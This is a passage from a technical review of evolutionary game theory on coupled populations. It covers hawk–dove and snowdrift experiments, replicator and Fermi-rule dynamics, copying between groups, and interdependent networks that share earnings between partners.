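Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some members of the dovish group played hawk at a loss in the hope of forcing the other group to give way. At κ = 1, a group that succeeds would earn 15 per encounter instead of 3. At κ = 0.8, the groups exchanged roles several times in some sessions, which fits this explanation. A simpler explanation is that doves lose less from mistakes. At κ = 1, a dove loses 3 by playing hawk, whereas a hawk loses 6 by playing dove.

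*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2010), an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, found the same asymmetry. Students in California played for two minutes at a time. In half the periods each student played against everyone else in the session, and in the other half only against the other group. The researchers changed the matching halfway through without telling anyone. By the end of a period, the two groups differed by 60 percentage points when they played only each other, against 23 when everyone played everyone. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 21 points in groups of five or six. Total earnings rose from 55% to 77% of the maximum, and inequality rose steeply.

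In the California experiment, however, 69% of choices at the end of a period were hawk when everyone played everyone, slightly above the predicted two-thirds. A general dislike of risk or of unequal outcomes should have lowered that share too, so the 58% in Düsseldorf is hard to attribute to either.

Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, offer noise as an explanation for both the missing hawks and the weak separation. In their model, players compare their own two options and choose hawk with probability

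1/(1 + exp(−λ × payoff advantage of hawk))

The formula has the same form as the Fermi rule, and a lower λ means more noise. Noise moves the share of hawks towards a half. It also delays the split, because small differences between the groups must outweigh the randomness before they can grow.

Martínez Martínez (2016), in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, found that λ = 2.51 fits the Düsseldorf data best overall. Solving the model's equations at that value puts the split just below κ = 0.6, which would explain why the sessions at 0.6 disagreed so much. But the same value gives 64% hawks in the mixing range, where the observed share was 58%. Matching the observed share would require a λ of about 0.45, and with that much noise the groups would not separate even at κ = 1. A single level of noise can therefore explain the delayed split but not most of the shortfall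 in hawks.

What players know may matter even more than noise. In *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) point out that participants in both experiments could see each strategy's exact payoff. They show that two groups can each keep a mix of hawks and doves when players judge strategies from a few encounters, even if they only meet members of the other group.

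With the laboratory payoffs and κ = 1, separation breaks down if newcomers try each strategy twice and keep the one that earned more, but it is stable if they try each three times. Near full separation, two trials as a hawk in the dovish group normally earn 0 and two as a dove earn 6, but meeting one rare dove raises the hawk total to 15. In the hawkish group, two trials as a hawk normally earn 30 and two as a dove earn 18, but meeting one rare hawk cuts the hawk total to 15. One such meeting therefore changes a newcomer's choice in either group, and two hawk trials give two chances of it, so the rare strategies grow in both groups. With three trials, a hawk in the hawkish group who meets one rare hawk still earns 30, which is more than the 27 from three trials as a dove.

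Arigapudi and colleagues use the example of people buying and selling houses. Under full separation, all buyers would be tough and all sellers would give way, or the reverse, and no deal would ever fail. Real markets are not much like that. The laboratory results support the theory when people have good information, but do not show how far it applies elsewhere.

### Slightly different games

The groups need not play the same game, and even a small difference between their payoffs can have a large effect. Let x₁* and x₂* be the shares of cooperators at which two snowdrift groups would settle if they never met. With κ below 1/2, and as long as both groups still mix, setting the payoffs of the two strategies equal in each group gives

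x₁ − x₂ = (x₁* − x₂*)/(1 − 2κ)

Two groups that would settle at 55% and 45% cooperation alone reach 75% and 25% when κ = 0.4. At κ = 0.45, one group cooperates fully and the other not at all. The link magnifies the difference because players do not distinguish between cooperators from the two groups. A few extra cooperators in one group make defection more rewarding in the other, and the resulting defectors make cooperation more rewarding in the first.

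Masuda (2013), in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*, analysed the case in which people meet regardless of group, which means κ = 1/2 when the groups are equal in size. The groups then cannot both remain mixed, however small the difference in payoffs. Masuda also gives a reason for people to copy only within their group. If two people value the same outcome differently, one's success is a poor guide for the other, so it makes sense to copy those with similar preferences.

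### The prisoner's dilemma against the snowdrift game

Now let one group play the prisoner's dilemma and the other the snowdrift game, with the same T and σ. The outcome follows directly from the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma group, a player who meets cooperators with probability m does worse by cooperating than by defecting, by

(T − 1)m + σ(1 − m)

This is positive for every m between 0 and 1. Meeting the other group changes m but not the sign, so cooperators die out in the prisoner's dilemma group at any κ. Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, found the same result in a model where each group prefers the behaviour that the other dislikes. When both groups faced a prisoner's dilemma, everyone ended up choosing the behaviour that counted as defection in their own group, however often the groups met.

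In the weak prisoner's dilemma, where σ = 0, contact with the snowdrift group speeds up the loss of cooperation. Defectors' payoff exceeds cooperators' by (T − 1)m, and cooperators in the snowdrift group keep m well above zero even when cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma group have become rare.

The snowdrift group responds in the opposite way. Once everyone in the other group defects, a snowdrift player meets cooperators only at home, with probability (1 − κ)x. Cooperation and defection pay equally well when this equals x*, the share at which the group would settle alone. The share of cooperators therefore becomes

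x = min(1, x*/(1 − κ))

The defectors from outside make cooperators scarce, so snowdrift players go on switching to cooperation until they meet cooperators as often as they did before, or until they have all switched. With T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, x* is 0.5 and the results are as follows:

| κ | Cooperators in the snowdrift group | Mean payoff, prisoner's dilemma group | Mean payoff, snowdrift group | Mean over both |
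|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Between κ = 0 and κ = 0.5, cooperation in the snowdrift group doubles, and so does the mean payoff over both groups. The snowdrift players still earn 0.75 throughout this range. The whole increase goes to the defectors in the other group, who exploit nobody at κ = 0 but exploit a fully cooperative group in half of their encounters at κ = 0.5. Beyond κ = 0.5, cooperation in the snowdrift group can't rise any further, and each additional encounter with the other group lowers the snowdrift players' payoff.

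At κ = 0.5, half of all players cooperate permanently, whereas cooperators would die out in the average game, the weak prisoner's dilemma. The model has no lattice to protect cooperators and no chance variation, so the difference comes entirely from players always keeping the same game and copying only those who share it. Averaging the two payoff tables misses this because it assumes that cooperators are equally common among the players of both games.

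The Fermi rule would leave these shares unchanged, but noisy choices like those in the Düsseldorf data would keep a few cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma group and a few defectors in the snowdrift group.

### One game at home and another away

The game can also depend on the opponent. Martínez Martínez extends the model so that players in both groups play one game within their own group and a different one with the other group, while each player uses the same strategy in both games. His example is people who face a prisoner's dilemma over public goods within their group and a hawk–dove conflict over resources with a neighbouring group.

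With T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5 in both games, a cooperator in group 1 earns κ(1 − x₂) − 0.5 more than a defector, where x₂ is the share of cooperators in group 2. If κ is below 1/2, this difference is negative for every x₂ and everyone defects. If κ is above 1/2, one group ends up cooperating fully and the other defecting fully, both at home and away. Frequent conflict with outsiders can therefore sustain cooperation inside a group that would otherwise lose it, but only in the group that cooperates with outsiders who defect.

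Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) tested 48 variants of such linked games in the laboratory. Their results largely agreed with the theory, but play ended further from the predicted outcome when the forces pulling it there were weak. Weak forces may partly explain the poor separation in the 2016 experiment, where the weakest pull towards the predicted outcome was a sixth as strong at κ = 0.6 as at κ = 1. They cannot fully explain it, because the weakest pull was slightly weaker at κ = 0.4, where the groups stayed together as predicted.

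## Linking groups through copying

When members of two groups meet but copy only members of their own group, cooperation dies out in the prisoner's dilemma group, however often they meet. Copying between groups can prevent this because defectors in the prisoner's dilemma group can copy successful cooperators in the snowdrift group. A small amount of copying between groups is enough to keep some cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma group permanently. It also reduces cooperation in the snowdrift group, and in a well-mixed population that loss can be larger than the gain in the prisoner's dilemma group.

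### Two networks with one link across

Santos and colleagues put 1,000 players in a prisoner's dilemma network and another 1,000 in a snowdrift network, with the same T and σ in both. Each player plays four randomly chosen neighbours in its own network and one contact in the other. With probability p, the player considers copying one of the four neighbours, and otherwise it considers copying its contact.

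Every run started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. The simulation ran for 10,000 generations, enough for each player to revise its strategy about 5,000 times, and the researchers then averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000 generations. They did 1,000 runs for each combination of T and σ.

At p = 1, where no one copies from the other network, both networks behave much as they would in isolation. Prisoner's dilemma cooperators survive only if T is close to 1 and σ is close to 0. At p = 0.95, players direct one in twenty of their copying attempts at the other network, which is enough to prevent full defection over most of the range of T and σ. The same is true at p = 0.9. Cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma network, but only as a small minority. Players have the same encounters at every value of p, so the difference is due only to copying between the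 networks.

Cooperation in the snowdrift network falls at the same time. As p decreases further, the two networks' cooperation levels move closer together, and between p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 they are almost equal, with the prisoner's dilemma network slightly lower. At σ = 0.5, every reduction in p raises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma network and lowers it in the snowdrift network, as long as p stays above zero.

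At p = 0, by contrast, cooperators and defectors coexist at every T and σ. Each player can copy only its one contact in the other network, so the population splits into 1,000 separate pairs. Once both members of a pair have the same strategy, neither can change. With random starting strategies, about a quarter of the pairs begin as two cooperators and another quarter as two defectors. The remaining pairs settle as soon as one member copies the other. Both networks therefore end with the same share of cooperators, which on average must lie between 25% and 75%, whatever the payoffs.

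Santos and colleagues explain the contrast through absorbing states, which are arrangements of strategies that copying cannot change. At p = 1 there are four absorbing states, because each network can be all cooperators or all defectors independently of the other. For p between 0 and 1 there are only two, with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. At p = 0, any arrangement in which both players in every pair use the same strategy is absorbing, so 1,000 pairs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ absorbing states. The odd result arises because each player has exactly one contact in the other network, and it disappears in a well-mixed population.

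### The well-mixed equations

In the well-mixed version, everyone plays everyone in both groups. Let x₁ be the share of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma group and x₂ the share in the snowdrift group. Santos and colleagues add a player's average payoff against its own group to its average payoff against the other. Cooperators and defectors in the two groups then earn

C₁ = x₁ + x₂ − (2 − x₁ − x₂)σ

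C₂ = x₁ + x₂ + (2 − x₁ − x₂)σ

D₁ = D₂ = T(x₁ + x₂)

With F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−βz)) for the Fermi rule, the shares change according to

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁)[p x₁ F(C₁ − D₁) + (1 − p) x₂ F(C₂ − D₁)] − x₁[p(1 − x₁) F(D₁ − C₁) + (1 − p)(1 − x₂) F(D₂ − C₁)]

dx₂/dt = (1 − x₂)[p x₂ F(C₂ − D₂) + (1 − p) x₁ F(C₁ − D₂)] − x₂[p(1 − x₂) F(D₂ − C₂) + (1 − p)(1 − x₁) F(D₁ − C₂)]

The first bracket in each equation is the rate at which a defector becomes a cooperator by copying a cooperator in its own group or the other group. The second is the rate at which a cooperator becomes a defector. Each player gets one revision per unit of time on average.

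To find out whether cooperators can come back from near extinction, suppose that almost everyone defects. Defectors then earn almost nothing, snowdrift cooperators earn 2σ and prisoner's dilemma cooperators lose 2σ. Let a = F(2σ), which is above one half. It is both the chance that a defector copies a snowdrift cooperator and the chance that a prisoner's dilemma cooperator copies a defector. If we drop all products of x₁ and x₂, the equations become

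dx₁/dt ≈ −[a − p(1 − a)]x₁ + (1 − p)a x₂

dx₂/dt ≈ (1 − p)(1 − a)x₁ + [pa − (1 − a)]x₂

The coefficients form a two-by-two matrix. Its diagonal entries add up to −(1 − p), and its determinant is −p(2a − 1)², where 2a − 1 equals tanh(βσ). The determinant is negative for every p above 0, so one of the two growth rates must be positive:

growth rate = ½[−(1 − p) + √((1 − p)² + 4p tanh²(βσ))]

Full defection is therefore unstable whenever p and σ are above 0. T does not appear in the formula, because a defector among defectors has nobody to exploit. It affects only how far cooperation can recover. With βσ = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

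| p | Growth rate of rare cooperators | Time for their number to double | Prisoner's dilemma cooperators per 100 snowdrift cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 4.3 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 30 | 90 |

Snowdrift cooperators earn more than anyone else when cooperation is rare, so defectors in both groups copy them. Those who switch in the prisoner's dilemma group lose by cooperating and soon go back to defecting, but others in the group copy the snowdrift cooperators in the meantime. This continued copying maintains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma group, even though cooperating there remains a disadvantage.

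Reseeding fails at p = 0. If a rare cooperator earns S more than the defectors, a defector who compares itself with the cooperator copies it with probability F(S), and the cooperator switches to defection with probability F(−S) when it compares itself with a defector. Both kinds of comparison happen about once per unit of time, so the cooperator is copied F(S)/F(−S) = exp(βS) times on average before it switches. With βσ = 0.5, a snowdrift cooperator is copied 2.7 times and a prisoner's dilemma cooperator 0.37 times.

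At p = 0, everyone who copies a snowdrift cooperator plays the prisoner's dilemma, and everyone who copies those players plays the snowdrift game. Over two rounds, one cooperator leaves 2.7 × 0.37 = 1 successor. The advantage in one group exactly cancels the disadvantage in the other, so σ no longer matters, and T above 1 favors defection as soon as defectors have cooperators to exploit. Santos and colleagues found full defection at p = 0 for all payoffs and at every β they tried.

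The well-mixed population had no region of full defection when p was above 0, but the random networks still had one at low p. This may be partly because each network had only 1,000 players, so a few cooperators could disappear by chance before they spread.

### How much cooperation survives, and at what cost

The growth rate describes only the start of a recovery. Solving the full equations with T = 1.5, σ = 0.5 and β = 1 gives the shares at which the groups settle:

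| p | Cooperators, prisoner's dilemma group | Cooperators, snowdrift group | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 66% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 35% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows the result for encounters alone when half of them are between groups. As p falls from its value in that row, cooperation falls steadily in the snowdrift group, but rises and then falls in the prisoner's dilemma group. The prisoner's dilemma group needs enough copying from outside to gain cooperators, but too much leaves fewer cooperators in the snowdrift group to copy.

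For these payoffs, the best p for the prisoner's dilemma group is about 0.6, but it depends strongly on β. Santos and colleagues found it near 0.9 under weak selection (β = 0.1) and near 0.25 under strong selection (β = 10). Under weak selection, snowdrift cooperators have only a slight advantage in each comparison and must spread mainly within their own group to keep their numbers up. Under strong selection, they win nearly every comparison with a defector while cooperation is rare, so the snowdrift group can sustain cooperation with far more copying from outside. Whether a given p counts as strong or weak coupling therefore depends on β.

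In this example, copying between the groups promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma group, but overall cooperation and earnings are highest without it. With no copying between the groups (p = 1), both earn 0.75 per encounter. At p = 0.9 the snowdrift players earn 0.64 and the prisoner's dilemma players 0.52, and at p = 0.5 they earn 0.41 and 0.25. The prisoner's dilemma group earns less despite gaining cooperators because it had been exploiting the snowdrift group, which no longer cooperates fully.

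Copying can have a better net effect on cooperation in networks than in the well-mixed example. Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) also coupled a snowdrift network with a prisoner's dilemma network in *Doubly effects of information sharing on interdependent network reciprocity*. According to the review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), sharing strategies raised cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma network by more than it lowered cooperation in the snowdrift network. One likely reason is that the snowdrift players had less cooperation to lose. In the well-mixed example, the snowdrift group cooperates fully before any copying, because half of its encounters are with defectors from outside. Networks with few or no encounters between groups lack that effect. Copied cooperators can also form clusters on a network, but not in a well-mixed population.

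### Do cooperators survive when everyone copies everyone?

At p = 0.5, with two groups of equal size, players ignore group membership both when they meet and when they copy, so the population is well mixed. Half the players permanently use S = +σ and the other half S = −σ. According to the equations above, cooperators survive in this population, but Wang and colleagues wrote in 2014 that cooperators never survive in a well-mixed multigame. In their account, the population behaves like the average game, here the weak prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators with S = −σ die out first, then those with S = 0, if there are any, and finally those with S = +σ. They summarized this without equations before turning to their lattice.

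Their model also uses fixed payoff tables, the Fermi rule, and players who copy only a strategy. Selection strength does not explain the disagreement either. They used K = 0.1 (β = 10). At that value, with T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, the equations give 29% cooperators among the prisoner's dilemma players and 61% among the snowdrift players.

Counting successors shows why averaging fails. If everyone copies everyone, a rare cooperator's successors are a random sample of the population, so cooperation grows from near zero whenever the average of exp(βS) over all players is above 1, where S is the lead over defectors. The exponential curve bends upwards, so gains from a positive S outweigh losses from an equally negative one. If βS is 1 for half the players and −1 for the other half, the average is (2.7 + 0.37)/2 = 1.54. Adding players with S = 0 pulls this average towards 1 but never below it. Any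 permanent differences in S around an average of zero are therefore enough to stop cooperators from dying out in a large population.

If players instead draw a new game at every encounter, the population behaves like the average game, as in the mixed games of Amaral and colleagues, and cooperators die out. Wang and colleagues cite this result for the version of their model with redrawn games. The statement that cooperators never survive is correct for that version, and the mistake appears to be extending it to fixed games.

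Population size could also matter, since any finite population without mutation eventually loses one of the strategies by chance. At β = 10, where 45% of players overall are cooperators, the expected time to this loss grows roughly exponentially with population size, so a population of thousands will keep both strategies in any realistic simulation. The time can be short under weak selection. At β = 0.1, the same payoffs support only about 4% cooperators, so a population of 100 would have around four and could easily lose them all.

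Another possible explanation is what players take over when they copy, which McAvoy and Hauert show matters in general. When players imitate, they change their strategy but keep their own payoff table. In biological reproduction, an offspring that replaces another individual can inherit both its parent's strategy and its parent's payoff table. The two processes are mathematically identical if everyone has the same payoff table, but not otherwise. When both are inherited, a strategy and its payoff table behave like a single combined strategy.

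Cooperators would survive here under inheritance, however. Snowdrift cooperators always earn more than prisoner's dilemma cooperators, while defectors earn the same in either game. Prisoner's dilemma cooperators would therefore die out first, as Wang and colleagues describe, but the remaining cooperators would all have S = +σ. They would settle at the usual snowdrift share, 50% when T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5. Redrawing the games is the only one of these assumptions that makes cooperators die out in a large population.

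This is consistent with McAvoy and Hauert's theorem that fixed games act like their average in the limit of weak selection. When βS is small, the average of exp(βS) exceeds 1 by only about (βS)²/2, which vanishes faster than the ordinary effects of selection. They also tested the limit on random networks of 500 players with three neighbours each. Clearing the snowdrift was worth 5 to everyone, but the work cost half the players about 2.6 and the other half about 5.4. The second half were in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma, because digging alone cost them more than it was worth. Cooperation in the mixture changed at the average of the rates in the two separate games when β was 0.01, but clearly not when β was 0.5.

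### Copying the majority instead of the successful

In the models so far, strategies spread between groups because they earn well. *Multiple effect of social influence on cooperation in interdependent network games* (Jiang, Li and Wang, 2015) links groups through copying that ignores earnings. It puts the prisoner's dilemma on one square lattice and the snowdrift game on another, and gives each player a partner at the same position on the other lattice. With probability s, a player adopts the most common strategy among its partner and the partner's four neighbours, apart from a 10% chance of choosing at random. With probability 1 − s, it copies a neighbour on its own lattice by the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. The games differ in P, which is 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma and −0.2 in the snowdrift game, while S is 0 in both.

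At T = 1.1, cooperation goes through three stages as s increases:

| Strength of the link | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Weak, such as s = 0.05 | Cooperators survive in the snowdrift game and almost vanish in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Intermediate, such as s = 0.45 | Cooperators die out in both games |
| Above about s = 0.47 | Cooperators take over both lattices |

The 2026 review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* describes majority copying as qualitatively similar to the model of Santos and colleagues. An important exception is the middle stage, where a moderately strong link destroys cooperation in the snowdrift group as well as the prisoner's dilemma group. Santos and colleagues found that linking the groups could rescue cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma group. Under majority copying, a lone snowdrift cooperator with high earnings has no special influence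 on the other lattice, because copying depends only on how many players use each strategy, and most of the players around it defect.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the sudden recovery to clusters of cooperators that grow in the same places on both lattices. In their simulations at s = 0.5, defectors first reduced the cooperators to small clusters, which then expanded and merged. Majority copying probably helps by straightening the edges of clusters, since a player who sticks out from a cluster tends to face a majority of the opposite strategy. Along a straight border at T = 1.1, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, whereas the defector opposite earns 1.7 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 in the snowdrift game. This benefit comes from conformity, which a model with one game could also include, and has little to do with linking two different games.

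### Copying only players with the same payoffs

At the opposite extreme, p = 1, players copy only those who use the same payoff table. Masuda showed that if everyone also meets everyone, two snowdrift groups with slightly different payoffs cannot both stay mixed.

Suppose T = 1.5 in both groups, with σ = 0.55 in group 1 and σ = 0.45 in group 2. Alone, the groups would settle at 52% and 47% cooperators. When they share one population, the outcome depends on their relative size:

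| Share of the population in group 1 | Cooperators in group 1 | Cooperators in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 75% | 0% |

Everyone meets cooperators at the same rate, which depends on the whole population. If cooperation and defection have equal payoffs in group 1 at that rate, they cannot also have equal payoffs in group 2, where cooperating with a defector has a lower payoff. The mix of strategies in at least one group must therefore keep changing until only one strategy remains there.

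Small differences in payoff take a long time to have this effect. Under the replicator equation, the log odds of cooperating, ln(x/(1 − x)), grow in each group at a rate equal to cooperators' payoff lead over defectors. When half of all players cooperate, that lead is 0.025 per encounter in group 1 and −0.025 in group 2. Two groups of equal size that both start at 50% cooperation reach about 92% and 8% after 100 units of time.

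If the payoffs are identical, an initial difference in the groups' odds lasts for good, because nothing pushes the groups apart or together. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, found similar permanence in a game with a third option. Players could contribute to a common fund, share in it without contributing, or stay out for a fixed payoff. In a single population, the three strategies keep cycling. In two groups whose members copy only within their own group, the shares of each strategy can instead settle if the groups start out different and neither is dominated by one strategy. The starting shares affect where the groups settle but not the overall share of cooperators once they do, so copying within groups makes cooperation steadier but not more common.

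Because the push towards opposite strategies is so weak when payoffs are similar, a little copying between groups is enough to undo it. Putting the two snowdrift groups from the table into the equations of Santos and colleagues, with equal sizes and β = 1, gives approximately these results:

| p | Cooperators in group 1 | Cooperators in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
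| 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 44% |

The prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift groups still differed greatly at p = 0.9, with 8% and 66% cooperators, because their payoffs differ by ten times as much. Masuda's nearly identical groups therefore separate sharply only if people are very strict about whom they copy.

Cooperation can also be protected in one group when players copy only members of their own group. Masuda considers repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperators stop cooperating with anyone who defects, and the groups differ in how much their members value future rounds. Let w be the weight that a player gives to each further round relative to the one before. If cooperating gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up, cooperation can be stable in a single population when w is above 1/3. If half the population is impatient and always defects, cooperation can still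 be stable in the patient half when its members have a w above 1/2. They lose something each time they meet a new defector, but they do not copy the defectors, and they gain enough from one another to make up for it.

Masuda also asks whether such selective copying would last if some players began to copy from everyone. When the groups have settled on opposite strategies, a player who copies from both will sometimes adopt the one that is worse under its own payoffs. It then does worse than more selective players in its group, so copying from everyone should not spread.

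The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma group in the model of Santos and colleagues. At T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, a member who copies a snowdrift cooperator earns 0.5 less in every encounter than by defecting, whatever the others do. Members who ignored the snowdrift group would copy fewer cooperators and earn more. If players could also learn whom to copy, the copying that sustains cooperation in this group would tend to disappear, along with the group's cooperators.

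## Linking two networks through shared earnings

Two groups can affect each other even if their members never meet or copy one another. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Interdependent Networked Game* (Jin and Wang, 2012) gives the example of a married couple. Each spouse deals with different people, but how well one does depends partly on how well the other does. In the paper's model, a player's partner sits at the same position on the other network and has its own strategy, unlike in models where one person plays on both networks and adds up the earnings.

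Linking two networks through shared earnings can help cooperators survive on both, but mainly when they form clusters in the same places. If a partner's earnings count for more than a player's own, the two networks can end up with very different levels of cooperation, even if players on both play the same game.

### What a partner's earnings can change

Jin and Wang use the rule

success = (1 − α) × own earnings + α × partner's earnings

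Players then copy neighbours on their own network by the Fermi rule, comparing success instead of earnings. Averaged over one network, the lead of cooperators over defectors is

(1 − α) × (cooperators' earnings − defectors' earnings) + α × (earnings of cooperators' partners − earnings of defectors' partners)

The first term is the usual advantage or disadvantage of cooperating, multiplied by 1 − α. On its own, this factor slows evolution without changing its direction. The second term is zero if cooperators and defectors have equally rich partners.

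In a well-mixed population with random partners, the second term starts at zero. It stays at zero under weak selection because a rich partner raises a defector's chance of being copied as much as a cooperator's. Cooperators then die out in the prisoner's dilemma at any α below 1, and the snowdrift group settles at its usual share of cooperators.

With T = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, a prisoner's dilemma cooperator earns 0.5 less per encounter than a defector. At α = 0.4, the first term is −0.3, so cooperators' partners would have to earn 0.75 more per encounter than defectors' partners to offset it. At α = 0.2, they would have to earn 2 more, which is the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game.

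Pairing cooperators with cooperators produces such a difference only if cooperators earn more than defectors. In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma they earn less, so this pairing would make the second term negative. On a lattice, however, a cooperator inside a cluster earns 4, while a defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing. If clusters occupy the same places on both lattices, cooperators therefore tend to have partners who earn more.

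Even a modest difference between partners can decide a close contest. In the weak prisoner's dilemma at T = 1.04, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.12, while a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3. These are the chances that the cooperator copies the defector when it compares itself with it (K = 0.1):

| Link | Partners' earnings | Chance of copying the defector |
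|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% |
| α = 0.4 | Equal | 67% |
| α = 0.4 | Cooperator's partner earns 1 more | 4% |
| α = 0.4 | Cooperator's partner earns 1 less | 99% |

The review *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks* (2015) describes a measure of how well the cooperators on two networks match. If 40% of players cooperate on each network and their strategies are unrelated, both partners cooperate in 16% of the pairs that link the networks, and any share above 16% is excess correlation.

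Many papers instead define success as own earnings + α × partner's earnings. This is Jin and Wang's rule with a weight of α/(1 + α) on the partner's earnings and all differences in success multiplied by 1 + α. The partner's weight is therefore one third at α = 0.5 and only one half at α = 1.

### Clusters in the same places

Jin and Wang studied the weak prisoner's dilemma on two square lattices with K = 0.1. Cooperation rose equally on both lattices as α increased towards 0.5. Without the link, pairs of cooperating partners occurred only where clusters on the two lattices happened to overlap. At α = 0.2 these pairs formed larger clusters, and at α = 0.4 they covered most of the system.

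*Interdependent network reciprocity in evolutionary games* shows the importance of matching clusters more clearly, using a public goods game. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Cooperators put 1 into each group's pot, and defectors put in nothing. The pot is multiplied by r and divided equally, so a cooperator gets back r/5 of each unit it contributes, which is a loss when r/5 is below 1.

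In this model, with h for the weight on neighbours at home and α for the weight on the partner's neighbours,

success = (1 − h − α) × own earnings + h × home neighbours' average + α × partner's neighbours' average

When both weights rose together from 0 to 0.45, the lowest r/5 at which cooperators survived fell from 0.748 to 0.33, and the value at which they took over completely fell from 1.09 to 0.35. The link between the lattices does not explain all of this effect, because sharing earnings with neighbours on the same lattice also favours cooperators. When Wang, Szolnoki and Perc varied the weights separately, raising h always helped cooperators. Raising α generally helped too, but had little effect when h was low.

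They then started a simulation with three circular clusters of cooperators, one present on both lattices and the other two each on only one. Only the cluster present on both survived, and it eventually spread over both lattices. They called this mechanism interdependent network reciprocity, which is ordinary network reciprocity with the added condition that clusters match across the networks.

In another test, repeatedly shuffling the strategies on one lattice kept clusters from forming there. Cooperators died out on the other lattice too, although its strategies were not shuffled. The test used r/5 = 0.7, at which cooperators on an isolated lattice die out anyway. The result therefore shows that cooperators on the undisturbed lattice had depended on support from the other, but it does not show that the link left them worse off than they would have been alone.

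The same condition holds in the prisoner's dilemma. Xia, Meng and Wang (2015), in *Heterogeneous Coupling between Interdependent Lattices Promotes the Cooperation*, started with a block of 40 by 40 cooperators at T = 1.05. The cooperators persisted only if both lattices had a block in the same place. Each player had a random link strength between −0.5 and 0.5, so a richer partner made some players less successful. Although the average strength was zero, cooperation was higher than on separate lattices. It rose more when both partners had the same strength than when each had its own, probably because a shared strength helps them settle on the same strategy.

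Linking each player to more than one person on the other lattice also helps cooperators survive. *Utility Evaluation Based on One-To-N Mapping in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2016) models players who add to their own earnings α times the average earnings of their partner and the partner's four neighbours. The temptation to defect, T, at which cooperators die out rose from about 1.04 without the link to as much as 1.16. At T = 1.07, cooperators died out with a weak link (α = 0.2) but survived with a stronger one (α = 0.4).

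### Linking only some of the players

*Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation* links only a random share of the players on two lattices, each to a partner on the other lattice. Linked players add α times their partner's earnings to their own. When α was large enough, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was highest with about half the players linked, at every temptation value tested.

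Linked players cooperated more than the rest. Their extra earnings made them more likely to be copied, so they became leaders, much like the snowdrift players in a mixed population. When Wang, Szolnoki and Perc cut the linked players' chance of being copied to 5% of its usual value, the benefit of the link disappeared. If everyone is linked, nobody stands out in this way. If fewer than about 19% are linked, the leaders are too far apart to sustain cooperation at high temptations. (In other models, which *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* describes, players gain a link by winning often.)

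*Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation* also reports a test with one-way links, in which players on the first lattice received earnings from the second but not the reverse. Cooperation rose slightly, but the extinction threshold did not move. The unchanged threshold is less informative than it seems, because above it the second lattice, which evolves in isolation, contains only defectors, who earn nothing from each other and so have no earnings to share. With two-way links, cooperators on each lattice can support those on the other before either group dies out.

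### A different game on each network

Wang, Pei and Wang (2014), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on interdependent networks*, put the prisoner's dilemma on one network and the snowdrift game on the other, with some players in contact with the other network. As the networks became more interdependent, cooperation rose dramatically in the prisoner's dilemma and fell in the snowdrift game. They called the fall "almost invisible" in the preprint.

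Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma grew fastest at intermediate levels of interdependence. This result concerns the speed of growth, whereas in the model of Wang, Szolnoki and Perc, the level of cooperation peaked when half the players were linked. On the prisoner's dilemma network, players with outside contacts had an advantage over those without in the evolution of cooperation. The published version adds that the reverse was true on the snowdrift network.

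It is not obvious that shared earnings alone would have these effects. In a well-mixed snowdrift group that has settled, cooperators and defectors earn the same on average, so a player gains nothing from having a cooperator rather than a defector as a partner. The second term in the cooperators' lead can then become positive only if players in some neighbourhoods of the snowdrift network earn more than those in others, and prisoner's dilemma cooperators have their partners in those neighbourhoods. Such differences can arise on a lattice, but clusters matter less in the snowdrift game.

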